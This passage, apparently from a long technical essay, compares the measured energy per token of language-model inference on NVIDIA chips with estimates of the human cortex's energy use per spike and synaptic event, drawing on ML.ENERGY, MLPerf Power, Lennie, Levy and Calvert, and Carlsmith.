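Measurements by the ML.ENERGY initiative at the University of Michigan make it possible to put numbers in. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, ran Qwen 3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on a single B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In ordinary conversation it used 0.209 J per token at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 J at 512. Subtracting one from the other gives

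k × (1/128 − 1/512) = 0.058 J, so k ≈ 9.9 J and m ≈ 0.13 J

| Batch size | Share of the fixed cost, k/b (J) | Cost per request, m (J) | Energy per token (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 0.13 | 10.0 |
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Increasing the batch size from one request to 16 saves more than 9 J per token, while increasing it from 16 to 256 saves only another 0.6 J. The two terms are equal at a batch size of about 75, and further increases save less and less energy.

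Two measurements will fit any formula with two unknowns, so this calculation doesn't test the formula, and the figure for batch size 1 is a long extrapolation. The energy of memory access provides a rough check. The model's weights take up 64 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and reading them at 5 pJ per bit takes about 2.6 J, a quarter of k. The chip would have to use the rest while waiting for the weights, which is plausible but makes 10 J look somewhat high.

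Direct measurements show a smaller gain from batching. Across tests of 46 models and 1,858 configurations on H100s and B200s, Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token three- to five-fold. Few of these cases resemble the worked example. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Different requests in a batch use different weights, so the chip has to load more of them as the batch grows, and k is not really fixed.

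Memory also limits the size of a batch. The model stores intermediate results for every request, and they take up more memory as the text gets longer. When Qwen 3 32B worked through hard science questions step by step, its answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, compared with 627 in conversation, and the B200 could hold only 128 requests instead of 512. Each token then took 0.312 J, twice the best figure for conversation, and each answer took 23 times as much energy. Adding chips normally increases energy use at a given batch size, but it can save energy when memory limits the batch. On one H100, OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B could run at most 64 requests at once. A second H100 provided enough memory for 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68 per cent.

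Larger batches make users wait longer, because a step that serves more requests takes more time. An operator who promises fast replies must therefore use more energy per token. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) criticises energy rankings that test every model at batch size 1, since commercial services don't run that way. However, someone who runs a model alone on a home computer does use a batch size of 1, so each token takes nearly all of the fixed energy of a step.

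### From peak to delivered efficiency

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak rate that a workload achieves. For an H100 generating text for one user in FP16, it can't exceed about 0.34 per cent. The chip's memory delivers 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, and each two-byte weight it delivers is used in one multiply-accumulate, or two FLOP. The chip can therefore perform only 3.35 × 10^12 FLOP/s, compared with its peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

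Power doesn't fall nearly as far. At 5 pJ per bit, reading memory at full speed takes about 134 W by itself. The chip also draws what Chung and colleagues call static power, whether or not its circuits are active. Any delay that leaves the arithmetic units idle wastes static power. In tests with video, the server's ordinary processor took so long to prepare the images that the accelerator had to wait for work, and energy per token rose to up to 15 times that of text.

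Faster arithmetic helps little when a chip is waiting for data. The H100's datasheet lists twice as many operations per joule in FP8 as in FP16, which implies that FP8 should halve the energy used for the same work. Chung and colleagues compared models in FP8 and in a 16-bit format at the same batch size. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, the FP8 version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 per cent, partly because converting numbers between formats takes extra work. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, it used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the median saving was only 11 per cent. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Yang and Armour kept their chips fully loaded, and the saving was still only about a quarter.

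The software that schedules requests matters about as much. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) found that two optimised serving programs, vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, used 25 to 40 per cent less energy per token than a basic one on the same H100s.

Newer chips save energy, but unevenly. When Chung and colleagues held response speed equal, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of 72 language-model comparisons, with a median reduction of 35 per cent. Results ranged from 82 per cent less energy to 53 per cent more. The H100 tended to use less energy when users wanted very fast replies, because several smaller chips working in parallel could meet the deadline with larger batches.

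All these figures are for the accelerator alone, and what a measurement includes can change which machine looks more efficient. Yang and Armour compared NVIDIA's GB10, a small desktop system, with a large workstation card. The GB10 used 39 per cent less energy when they counted only its graphics processor, but this left out its memory, which the card's figure included. When they counted the GB10's whole package, it used 3 per cent more energy than the card.

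Besides its accelerators, a data centre uses energy for host processors, networking, cooling, power conversion and machines kept idle in case demand rises. Accelerators account for 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy, according to Chung and colleagues, so the total is 1.4 to 2 times what the accelerators use. Yang and Armour report that Google measured a ratio of about 1.7 for its own AI service.

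### MLPerf Power

Most published efficiency figures come from dividing a chip's speed by its rated power. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) argue against this in *MLPerf Power*, because the rating is a limit for designing the cooling and is often far higher than the power the machine draws. MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies submit results for standard AI tasks. Its power tests require them to measure the power the whole system draws while it runs those tasks.

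For a server that answers queries, a certified power analyser measures the electricity used over at least 60 seconds, and the score is the number of samples processed per joule. The answers must also reach a set accuracy, so a company can't raise its score by cutting precision until the model fails. Training clusters are too large for such instruments, so their operators use the machines' built-in sensors and may estimate the power of network switches. The tests exclude separate cooling equipment and storage machines. They also exclude the building's overheads, which Tschand and colleagues consider a property of the data centre, not the AI system.

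The first large analysis, by Tschand and colleagues, covered 1,841 results from 60 systems, from microcontrollers to training clusters. In it, DLRM-v2, a model that recommends products or content, used 2.3 times as much energy per query as the image classifier ResNet, although it did only 6 per cent more multiply-accumulates. They attribute the difference to the data that recommendation models must fetch from memory.

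Stricter accuracy targets also reduced efficiency. For the language model BERT, servers that had to keep 99.9 per cent of the original model's accuracy were on average half as efficient as those that had to keep 99 per cent. The stricter target ruled out 8-bit integers, so companies used FP16. After chips with FP8 arrived, efficiency at the stricter target reached about 85 per cent of that at the looser one.

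The largest efficiency gain was on two language models, GPT-J and Llama 2, where efficiency rose more than 100-fold in about a year. No new chip improves efficiency by nearly that much, so much of the gain probably reflects poorly optimised first entries. Where companies submitted the same hardware in two successive rounds, software alone improved efficiency in 89 per cent of cases, and by more than half in 18 per cent.

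Only 12 of the results were for training, but they show how networking adds to energy use. In one series, companies adapted Llama 2 70B to a new task on clusters of different sizes. With 64 times as many accelerators, the job took 93 per cent less time but used 3.8 times as much energy. The useful work was the same, so the work done per joule fell to about a quarter. Tschand and colleagues attribute the extra energy to the time chips spend exchanging results with one another and the power used by the switches between them.

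The benchmark's figure for answering queries with Llama 2 70B also allows an estimate of delivered efficiency. A server used 111.4 J per answer, with an estimated 292 tokens in each, or about 0.38 J per token. Generating a token takes roughly two FLOP per weight, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP in all:

1.4 × 10^11 FLOP ÷ 0.38 J ≈ 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP/J

### From the datasheet to the wall

The same method can be applied to a B200 running Qwen 3 32B. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (King and Leleu, 2026) gives the chip's energy use as 0.89 pJ per FP16 multiply-accumulate, or about 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J. This figure is analytical rather than measured, and is close to the rating of the GB200 version of the chip. Generating one token takes about 2 × 32 × 10^9 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP, which would use 0.028 J at this peak efficiency.

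Conversation used a measured 0.151 J at the largest batch size tested. Multiplying this by 1.7, Google's ratio to account for everything outside the working accelerators, gives 0.26 J at the wall.

| Stage | Energy per token (J) | Useful FLOP/J | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet peak | 0.028 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 100% |
| Measured at the chip | 0.151 | 4.2 × 10^11 | 19% |
| Estimated at the wall | 0.26 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 11% |

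The last step is the weakest, because Google's ratio describes its own data centres and chips. With the broader range of 1.4 to 2, the result lies between 2.1 and 3.0 × 10^11 FLOP/J. The count of useful operations is also a little low, because it includes only the multiply-accumulates that use the model's weights to generate text, while the measured energy also covers processing the user's prompt and computing attention over the conversation so far.

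These are favourable conditions, with 512 requests sharing the chip. When the same model reasons at length, efficiency at the wall falls to about 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP/J, or 5 per cent of the peak. If the brain achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, as in the worked example in the first section, it is about 22 times as efficient as the B200 by the datasheet figure. Measured at the wall, it is about 200 times as efficient for conversation and 400 times for long reasoning.

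## Where the energy goes in the cortex

The comparisons so far have used 20 W for the brain's power. Researchers infer this figure from the fuel the brain takes from the blood, because they can't measure its power directly.

### Measuring the 20 watts

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, which its cells burn with oxygen to make ATP. It stores very little fuel, so the blood must deliver both without interruption, through about 400 miles of fine vessels according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, gives 77 milligrams a minute as the median glucose consumption of a young adult's brain. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15,600 J, so

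0.077 g/min × 15,600 J/g ÷ 60 s/min ≈ 20 W

Oxygen consumption gives a slightly lower figure than 20 W. An adult brain uses about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, according to Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*. That is a fifth of what the resting body uses, though the brain makes up only 2 per cent of its weight. Each millilitre burns enough glucose to release about 21 J, which comes to 17 W. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure. Much of the gap arises because the brain doesn't burn 8 to 15 per cent of the glucose it takes up, some of which becomes lactate. The 20 W is therefore the energy content of the glucose taken up, and the 17 W is closer to the energy released. The two measurements come from different groups of people, so the match may be partly luck.

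Researchers find which regions use the most glucose by injecting a radioactive version of it and scanning the head with positron emission tomography (PET). Cells take up the tracer as they would glucose but cannot process it past the first chemical step, so it builds up where consumption is high. The scan therefore shows how much glucose a region takes in, but not what the cells do with it afterwards.

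A demanding mental task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent, or roughly one watt, according to Jamadar and colleagues. Raichle gives a similar figure in *The restless brain* (2015) and credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with first noticing, more than fifty years earlier, how little consumption changes. Sleep and anaesthesia do lower it.

Energy use changes more in individual regions. When people go from darkness to a rich flickering pattern, their visual cortex takes up about 50 per cent more glucose, according to Lennie. But Faria-Pereira and Morais report that stimulating the visual cortex raises its ATP production by only 12 to 17 per cent. These figures come from separate experiments, but one would expect glucose uptake to rise more than ATP production. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025) explain in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* that glucose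 use briefly rises faster than oxygen use when neurons become active, and that glucose yields much less ATP if cells don't burn it fully.

The brain's total energy use stays nearly level during a task partly because other regions become less active while those doing the task become more active. Most of the energy also goes to upkeep and to activity unrelated to the task, such as consolidating memories. Jamadar and colleagues cite modelling work suggesting that this background activity is useful, since a much quieter brain would save energy but respond slowly. Background activity also makes a task's energy use harder to define, because counting the brain's whole 20 W instead of the one extra watt gives a figure 20 times as high.

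### How signalling uses energy

A neuron keeps its internal concentration of sodium ions low and its internal concentration of potassium ions high. The pumps that maintain these concentrations push out three sodium ions and bring in two potassium ions for each ATP molecule they split (Karbowski, 2014, *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*). Each signal lets some sodium back in, and the pumps must then remove it.

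Lennie's figures allow an estimate of the energy needed to pump out the sodium that enters a neuron at a single synapse. A successful transmission lets about 6.7 × 10^-14 coulombs of charge into the receiving neuron. Each sodium ion carries 1.6 × 10^-19 coulombs, so this is about 420,000 ions. The pumps remove three ions per ATP molecule, so they need about 140,000 ATP molecules. At 8 × 10^-20 J each, that is about 1.1 × 10^-14 J, or 11 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule).

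A spike travelling down an axon uses far more energy, for the same reason that a long wire does on a chip. The voltage has to change across the whole membrane, so the energy grows with the membrane's area. A human cortical neuron has about 100 mm of axon within the cortex, counting all the branches. One spike lets about 2.4 billion sodium ions into the axon, and pumping them out takes nearly 800 million ATP molecules.

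Ions also leak through the membrane when a neuron is silent, so the pumps must work continuously to maintain its voltage, called the resting potential. Lennie estimates that this takes about 860 million ATP molecules a second.

### From rat neurons to the human cortex

David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published the first detailed energy budget of this kind in 2001. They counted the ions that cross the membrane in each process, converted the counts to ATP use and multiplied by how often the process happens. Their budget covered signalling in the grey matter of rodents, which contains cell bodies, dendrites, synapses and local axons. With neurons firing four times a second on average, spikes, or action potentials, used 47 per cent of the energy, and the currents they set off in receiving neurons used 34 per cent. Maintaining resting potentials took 13 per cent. The rest went on releasing and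 recycling glutamate, the main chemical that excites other neurons.

Lennie scaled this budget up to the human cortex. He assumed that single synapses work alike in both species, but that a human neuron has more of them and that its axons and dendrites are 2.5 times as long. With 7 × 10^8 synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, the human cortex has 17,500 synapses per neuron. He also assumed that half of all spikes arriving at a synapse release no glutamate, which leaves 8,750 successful transmissions per spike.

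| Process | ATP per spike | Energy (pJ) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currents in receiving neurons | 1.2 × 10^9 | 96 | 52% |
| Spike along the axon | 7.9 × 10^8 | 63 | 33% |
| Spike in dendrites and cell body | 1.5 × 10^8 | 12 | 6% |
| Releasing and recycling glutamate | 2.1 × 10^8 | 17 | 9% |
| Total | 2.4 × 10^9 | about 190 | 100% |

A human spike thus uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's. Yet a gram of human cortex consumes only a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex, so human neurons must fire much less often. Lennie worked out how often from the energy available. Scans show that the human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At that rate, its 475 grams account for 44 per cent of the brain's glucose consumption. Each glucose molecule yields 30 ATP molecules, so the cortex produces 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute.

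Drugs that disable the sodium pump cut the brain's energy use by about half, so Lennie allotted half of the ATP, 1.7 × 10^21 molecules a minute, to pumping. Resting potentials in neurons and in glia, the brain's other cells, take 1.3 × 10^21. That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 for the ions that spikes let in. With 2.2 × 10^9 ATP per spike for pumping and 1.9 × 10^10 neurons, the average rate is

3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 60) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

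or one spike per neuron every six seconds. Neurons in a monkey's cortex can fire 100 times a second during a task, so a few busy neurons must coexist with a great many silent ones. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the energy supply allows only one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment. An average of 1.8 spikes a second throughout the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body.

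The estimate of 0.16 spikes a second is sensitive to its assumptions because it comes from subtracting one large number from another of similar size. If the pumps use 40 per cent of the ATP instead of 50, the rate falls to 0.02, and if they use 60 per cent it rises to 0.30. Lennie also combined several assumptions that all favour a higher rate and got 0.94. Even that is less than a quarter of the rate that Attwell and Laughlin used for the rat, so the conclusion that spikes are scarce in the human cortex is more certain than the exact rate.

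### Revisions and open disputes

Attwell and Laughlin based their estimate for action potentials on the squid giant axon. During a spike, sodium flows in and raises the voltage, then potassium flows out and lowers it. In the squid the two flows overlap and partly cancel, so much more sodium enters than the change in voltage requires. Later experiments showed that in mammals the sodium channels have mostly closed by the time the potassium channels open. According to Larios and colleagues, sodium entry is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum.

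Clare Howarth and colleagues therefore redid the calculation in *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012). Faria-Pereira and Morais give the revised shares for grey matter as 43 per cent for synaptic transmission, 17 per cent for action potentials, 15 per cent for resting potentials and 25 per cent for housekeeping, such as making proteins and moving materials around the cell. If housekeeping is left out, as it was in the 2001 budget, action potentials take about 23 per cent of the energy instead of nearly half, and synaptic transmission takes about 57 per cent.

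The table compares these figures with Lennie's and with those in the review by Jamadar and colleagues, who use a more recent budget. The first two entries in Lennie's column are approximate because he gives a combined share of 13 per cent for spikes and the currents they cause.

| Share of energy | Rodent, 2001 | Revised, 2012 | Grey matter, 2025 review | Human, Lennie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 17% | 9% | about 5% |
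| Synaptic transmission | 40% | 43% | 61% | about 8% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 15% | 20% | 38% |
| Housekeeping and other | – | 25% | 11% | about 48% |

Lennie's column differs greatly from the others mainly because of its low firing rate. At four spikes a second, a human neuron would use about 11 times as much ATP on spikes and their effects as on its resting potential. At 0.16 spikes a second, it uses less than half as much on spikes and their effects as on its resting potential. Whether signalling uses most of the brain's energy, as is often said, therefore depends on how often neurons fire, which is poorly known in people. Raichle quotes a range of 60 to 80 per cent for signalling but advises caution.

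White matter, which consists mainly of long insulated axons, uses roughly 40 per cent as much energy as grey matter. According to Jamadar and colleagues, only 18 per cent of this energy goes on signalling, while 58 per cent goes on maintaining resting potentials.

Recent reviews still disagree about how much energy synapses use. Axon endings store glutamate in tiny packets called vesicles, which they must retrieve and refill after use. Larios and colleagues suspect that the standard budgets underestimate the energy this takes, because retrieval slows dramatically when experimenters block the production of ATP. That experiment shows that retrieval needs ATP, but doesn't measure how much. Faria-Pereira and Morais cite an estimate that restoring the acidity inside vesicles takes about 44 per cent of the energy that rat axon endings use at rest. But these endings use only part of a neuron's energy.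 Doubling Lennie's figure for release and recycling would raise his estimate of the energy of a spike by less than a tenth.

The chance that a spike releases any glutamate matters more. Karbowski thinks the early budgets probably set it too low. Lennie notes that at body temperature, when spikes are infrequent, fewer than 20 per cent of the spikes arriving at a synapse fail to release glutamate, compared with the 50 per cent he assumed. A failure rate of 20 per cent would raise the energy used per spike by about a third and lower the sustainable rate to 0.12 spikes a second.

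Inhibitory synapses, which make the receiving neuron less likely to fire, use little energy in all these budgets. They mostly work by letting in chloride ions, which are already close to balance across the membrane, so there is little to pump back. In *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, Menzikov, Zaichenko and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that some of the receptors at these synapses split ATP themselves, which would make inhibition use more energy, and they review evidence on both sides. There is firmer evidence that some inhibitory neurons use a lot of energy. According to Larios and colleagues, one fast-firing type is packed with mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, and uses considerably more energy per spike than excitatory neurons do.

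### The energy of one synaptic event

For the synaptic event, the brain's nearest counterpart to a multiply-accumulate, Lennie's figures give a marginal energy, meaning the extra energy the cortex uses because the event happened:

2.4 × 10^9 ATP × 8 × 10^-20 J ≈ 1.9 × 10^-10 J per spike

1.9 × 10^-10 J ÷ 17,500 synapses ≈ 1.1 × 10^-14 J, or about 10 fJ

This figure includes a share of the energy needed to send the spike down the axon. It is an average over spike arrivals that release glutamate, which use about 17 fJ each, and those that don't, which use about 4 fJ each.

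The disputes above don't change this figure much. It would fall to about 6 fJ if sending the spike took no energy, and rise to about 15 fJ if only a fifth of arrivals failed. Jamadar and colleagues also quote a later estimate that excitatory neurons use 1.58 × 10^9 ATP per spike for synaptic transmission, close to the 1.4 × 10^9 in Lennie's table. By comparison, a recent chip uses about 300 fJ for the multiplication and addition alone in FP16.

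The ATP figure omits the energy lost in making ATP, which resembles the loss in a computer's power supply. The cortex's 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute supply about 4.5 W, but making them uses nearly 9 W of glucose energy, about half of which turns to heat before the ATP does any work. The brain's 20 W is a measure of glucose energy, and on that basis a synaptic event takes about 22 fJ.

Marginal energy also leaves out everything the cortex would use without the event, above all resting potentials and upkeep. Including them requires dividing the cortex's whole consumption among its synapses. At 7 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre, Lennie's cortex has about 3.3 × 10^14 of them, and each one's share is about 170,000 ATP molecules a second. Karbowski reached a similar range for primates, 160,000 to 280,000, in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in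 mammalian brains* (2012). Lennie's value comes to 13.6 fJ a second. If a spike arrives 0.16 times a second, the all-in energy is

13.6 fJ/s ÷ 0.16 events/s ≈ 85 fJ per event

| What is counted | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|
| Current in the receiving neuron only | about 5 fJ |
| The event's share of the whole spike, as ATP | 11 fJ |
| The same, as glucose | 22 fJ |
| All energy used by the cortex, as ATP | 85 fJ |
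| All energy used by the cortex, as glucose | about 170 fJ |

The rows differ by a factor of more than 30, although they all describe the same cortex firing at the same rate. The last two are much less certain than the others because they depend on that rate. At 0.02 spikes a second, the all-in ATP figure would be nearly 700 fJ. Under the assumptions that gave Lennie 0.94 spikes a second, it would be about 18 fJ, not far above the marginal energy.

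Marginal energy is the better figure to compare with the energy of arithmetic on a chip. The all-in figure is better compared with a measurement at a server's wall socket, because it includes the energy the brain must use to maintain its resting potentials, just as the server measurement includes unavoidable leakage in its chips.

Karbowski's 2012 study found that energy use per synapse hardly changes as young mammals grow. The number of synapses in a given volume of cortex often rises and later falls, and energy use rises and falls with it. He infers that synapses account for most of the cortex's energy use, often 90 per cent or more, which seems incompatible with the roughly 8 per cent in Lennie's budget. Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of what belongs to a synapse. More synapses come with more axon and dendrite to connect them, so a correlation between synapse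 numbers and energy use can't separate the energy used by the synapses from the energy needed to keep the surrounding membrane charged.

### Computation or communication?

These budgets divide the energy by biological process. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided it by purpose to find out how much goes to computation. They estimated that computation in the human cortex uses 0.1 W of ATP, while communication uses 3.5 W, 35 times as much.

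The result depends on how Levy and Calvert define computation. In their account, a neuron uses its inputs to estimate or predict a hidden quantity and encodes the estimate in the time between one spike and the next. The energy of computation is then the ATP needed to pump out the ions that excitatory inputs let in during that interval. Communication includes sending spikes, recycling vesicles and keeping the axons at their resting potential. In *Brain power* (2021), a commentary in *PNAS*, Vijay Balasubramanian reports that Levy and Calvert assign another 27 per cent of the cortex's energy to building and maintaining synapses, which he connects with learning. If those three categories cover everything, the total is about 4.9 W, close to the 4.5 W of ATP that follows from Lennie's figures.

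The split between communication and computation is less certain. At Lennie's firing rate, the currents in receiving neurons use about 0.29 W, nearly three times Levy and Calvert's figure for computation. Even if all the other energy in Lennie's estimate for the cortex counted as communication, the ratio of communication to computation would be only about 15 to 1. Spikes and all their effects use less than 0.6 W at that rate, so Levy and Calvert's figure of 3.5 W for communication requires either more frequent spikes or a much higher estimate of the energy used by resting axons.

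Levy's estimates have also changed greatly. In 2014, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish attributed 99.998 per cent of a neuron's energy to communication, about 50,000 times as much as to computation. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) put the ratio at a little over 20. The estimates agree that communication dominates, but a ratio that changes this much with the definitions and the energy accounting is not a measured property of the cortex.

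Levy and Calvert used the partition to explain why neurons have so many inputs. Each additional input improves a neuron's estimate by less than the one before, but takes about the same energy to handle. If only computation used energy, a neuron would get the most information per joule by firing after few inputs. But communicating each spike also takes a lot of energy, so it is more efficient to gather more evidence before firing. They made two predictions of how many successful transmissions should precede a spike, 2,500 and 2,000, and the lower one is close to the most energy-efficient number. This agreement is their main evidence that evolution has tuned neurons for information per joule, even though they find that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times the ideal minimum energy (a later section discusses that factor).

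Lennie's numbers give a higher count. If all neurons fire at the same average rate, each receives one spike at every synapse for each spike it sends. With 17,500 synapses and half the arriving spikes failing to transmit, that is 8,750 successful transmissions, about four times Levy and Calvert's optimum. The number of synapses and their failure rate are both uncertain enough to account for this difference, so the close match between the two predictions is weaker support than it first appears.

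Balasubramanian considers computation subtler and harder to define than communication. The optic nerve communicates when it carries visual signals from the eye to the brain unchanged, while a neuron in the visual cortex computes when it signals that a horizontal bar is present. He considers estimation and prediction general enough to include other views of what a neuron does, such as treating it as a logic gate.

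Even a broad definition of computation leaves unclear which of the brain's energy use counts as computation. Balasubramanian explains that Levy and Calvert count the excitatory currents as computation. He also cites Attwell and Laughlin's finding that action potentials and their effects on receiving neurons dominate the brain's energy use, and he classes those processes as communication. Excitatory currents are the main effect on receiving neurons, so they seem to count as both. A synapse delivers a signal and weights it at the same time, and no measurement can separate the energy used for each.

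In comparisons with hardware, dividing the brain's operations by 0.1 W instead of 20 W makes the brain look 200 times as efficient. The equivalent calculation for a chip would count only the power used for arithmetic, which would raise the H100's peak FP16 efficiency less than fivefold.

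## How many operations the brain does per joule

The most direct way to measure the brain's operations is to count each synaptic event (a spike arriving at a synapse) as one multiply-accumulate.

### Counting synaptic events

Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses in the brain, 10^14 to 10^15, by an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and divides by 20 W:

10^14 × 0.7 ÷ 20 W = 3.5 × 10^12 events per joule

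10^15 × 0.7 ÷ 20 W = 3.5 × 10^13 events per joule

The tenfold range comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses. Synapses are hard to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them, and because they start to decay soon after death.

Olin-Ammentorp compared these figures with a survey of 170 AI accelerators. Most did fewer than 3.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approached or exceeded that figure. If the trend continues, within about a decade a multiplication on a chip could take no more energy than a synaptic event.

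Chipmakers, however, usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so a synaptic event treated as equivalent to one should also count as two. Counted this way, the brain does 7 × 10^12 to 7 × 10^13 FLOP/J, or 5 to 50 times as many as an H100 at its dense FP16 peak. But NVIDIA's Rubin chip does 15.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J in FP4, about twice the lower figure for the brain.

Lennie's figures give a separate estimate for the cortex. It has 3.3 × 10^14 synapses, fires 0.16 times per second on average and takes 44 per cent of the brain's glucose, or about 8.8 W:

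3.3 × 10^14 × 0.16 ÷ 8.8 W ≈ 6 × 10^12 events per joule

With the same number of synapses, Olin-Ammentorp's firing rate and power would give about 12 × 10^12 events per joule. Lennie's firing rate is less than a quarter of Olin-Ammentorp's, but the cortex uses less than half the brain's power, so using Lennie's rate and the cortex's power only halves the result. In the table's comparison of the brain with the H100, each event counts as two FLOP.

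| What is counted | Synapses | Spikes per second | Power (W) | Events per joule | Brain's lead over H100, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain, fewest synapses | 10^14 | 0.7 | 20 | 3.5 × 10^12 | 5 times |
| Whole brain, most synapses | 10^15 | 0.7 | 20 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 50 times |
| Cortex, Lennie's main estimate | 3.3 × 10^14 | 0.16 | 8.8 | 6.0 × 10^12 | 8 times |
| Cortex, Lennie's highest estimate | 3.3 × 10^14 | 0.94 | 8.8 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 50 times |

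A quieter cortex counts as less efficient by this measure. The figure for total energy use comes from scans, so a lower firing rate means dividing the same energy among fewer events. But a brain that reaches the same decision with fewer spikes is surely the better design. One way to avoid this problem is to count only the extra energy each event uses, about 22 femtojoules of glucose energy on Lennie's figures. That gives 4.5 × 10^13 events per joule at any firing rate, but leaves out the energy that keeps the cortex alive and ready to respond.

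Carlsmith found that average firing rates reported from recordings of living brains ranged from 0.01 to 10 spikes per second, and the experts he consulted tended to use 1 to 10. Electrodes may pick up active cells more readily than quiet ones. On one estimate, more than 90 per cent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. Carlsmith therefore gave most weight to estimates based on energy, such as Lennie's, and used 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

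### Carlsmith's four methods

In a 2020 report, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, such as reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week. He consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to forecast when AI would match human abilities. The ranges in the table come from his summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, or follow from the assumptions he gives there.

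| Method | Approach | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its abilities | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, from the retina | Scale up from programs that do part of the retina's work | 10^12 to 10^20 |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Scale up from a network that recognises images | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Divide the brain's power by the least energy that erasing bits requires | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
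| Communication | Infer computing capacity from how fast the brain moves signals | from 10^14 or less to 3 × 10^17 |

The range based on the retina is so wide because it combines two very different estimates of how much the retina computes. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith scaled both up by factors of 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether he compared the retina with the brain by mass, number of neurons, energy use or another measure. Moravec's estimate is probably too low, since the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in lighting. The networks may use far more arithmetic than the task requires, since nobody has shown that their designs are necessary.

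For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with EfficientNet-B2, a network that classifies an image in about 10^9 FLOP. People recognise roughly ten images a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. He then guessed how much of the brain does comparable work and how much larger the network would need to be to match human vision. He calls these guesses "very made-up", but the result is still weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

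The communication method has produced two conflicting estimates. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the brain moves information no faster than NVIDIA's V100 chip, which would limit its computing capacity to 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, compared synaptic events with the steps supercomputers take when searching a network of connected points. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every such step per second, and the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That ratio reflects how engineers design supercomputers, and there is no particular reason for the brain to share it. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail.

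The limit method depends on Landauer's principle, which a later section covers. Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method when he judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task. He saw less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. At 20 W, that rate would be 5 × 10^19 FLOP/J.

These figures are estimates of how many operations per second would be enough to match the brain, not how many the brain performs, and a better method than the brain's might need fewer. They also assume that the computer has the right software and enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. The units in real chips are rarely fully busy, so matching the brain in practice could take much more hardware than the FLOP/s figure implies.

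### Where the mechanistic range comes from

The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model synapses, the firing of neurons, learning and any other signalling. For synapses, Carlsmith multiplied 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second to get 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each event, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP may be enough because a spike either arrives or doesn't, so a model can add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage without multiplying. If so, counting each event as a full multiply-accumulate doubles the brain's true figure. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds takes 40 FLOP. The upper allowance of 100 FLOP covers his estimate and leaves some margin for other complications.

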